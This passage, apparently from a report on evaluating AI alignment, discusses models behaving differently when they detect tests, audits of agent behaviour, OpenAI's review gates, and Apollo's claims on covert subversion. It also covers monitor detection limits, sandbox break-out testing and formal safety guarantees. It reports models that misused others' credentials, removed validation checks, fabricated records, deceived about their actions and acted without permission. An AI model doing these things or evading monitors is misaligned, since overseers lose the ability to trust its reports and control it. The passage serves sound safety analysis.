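Alignment tests are a particularly uncertain proxy because a model may recognise the test and infer what it measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respected warnings it met during a task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

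The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to explain much of the gap. It succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was a test made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and stating the wrong one lowered it.

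For an approval gate, how much the gap varies from model to model matters more than its average size. If two models behaved equally well in use but had the smallest and largest gaps in the study, their test scores would differ by 27 points. A gate could then accept a worse model or reject a better one. Some of this variation may arise because the test situations only roughly matched the real ones.

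Developers can improve a test by building it from failures that happened in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and found that improving the model's results on them also made its behaviour safer in use. This is direct evidence for a bridge premise, although it comes from the developer and concerns known failures.

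OpenAI looks for unknown failures by giving auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents this as a supplement to fixed tests and to monitoring during training and use. Infobae reports that the audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. These findings prove that the failures exist, but an audit that finds nothing may have missed failures because the auditor did not search well enough.

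OpenAI has already used a comparison with an earlier model to stop a release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, where it was more deceptive about its actions and more likely to go ahead without permission. An imperfect proxy can be good enough for stopping a release, because a developer loses time and money if it wrongly withholds a model but may cause harm if it wrongly releases one.

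By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and isolating the model from the internet, which makes the safety case less dependent on alignment scores. OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, so the result depends on how capable those models are and how hard they try.

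Outside assessors will examine some of the claims. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It divides the question into four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
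2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose monitors find no attempt in 10,000 sessions. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of attempts is about 0.03 per cent of sessions if the monitors would catch every attempt, but 0.3 per cent if they would catch only one in ten. If a model makes attempts only when it expects to avoid detection, the clean record is very weak evidence that attempts are rare.

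thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also doubts that following all of OpenAI's training guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it.

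### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers want to replace much of this testing with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

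This approach covers rare cases that tests would miss. It also lets people inspect the specification and the world model, which may be much easier to understand than a large neural network. When a system is updated, the verifier could check it against the same specification, so the new version's safety would not depend on a comparison with the old one. In 2026, Anisimov and colleagues published a certificate for updated policies, showing that this can work in small grid worlds if the map of dangerous states is correct.

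Critics object that the specification is itself a proxy for what people mean by safety, and that the world model is a proxy for the world. The audits of verified software found faults of both kinds, in specifications and in assumptions about the surrounding system. In its safety-case sketches, Anthropic says that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It still aims for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

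The automatic brake shows how far a proof can answer this objection. A car travelling at speed v, on a road with friction coefficient μ, needs a braking distance of

v² / (2μg),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, that is 14 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and 33 metres on a snowy one with μ = 0.3. A proof that assumes a dry road therefore guarantees nothing in snow. But the world model does not have to be exact. If the proof assumes that μ is at least 0.3, the guarantee holds on any road with that much grip or more. This is a one-sided bridge premise, and engineers can test it by measuring roads. The price is caution, because the car has to leave more room or drive more slowly even when the road is dry.

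Pedestrian detection is harder to handle this way because the specification would have to define which camera images contain a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula for that. Engineers could prove that the car brakes in time whenever the network reports a pedestrian, but they would still need tests to estimate how often the network misses one.
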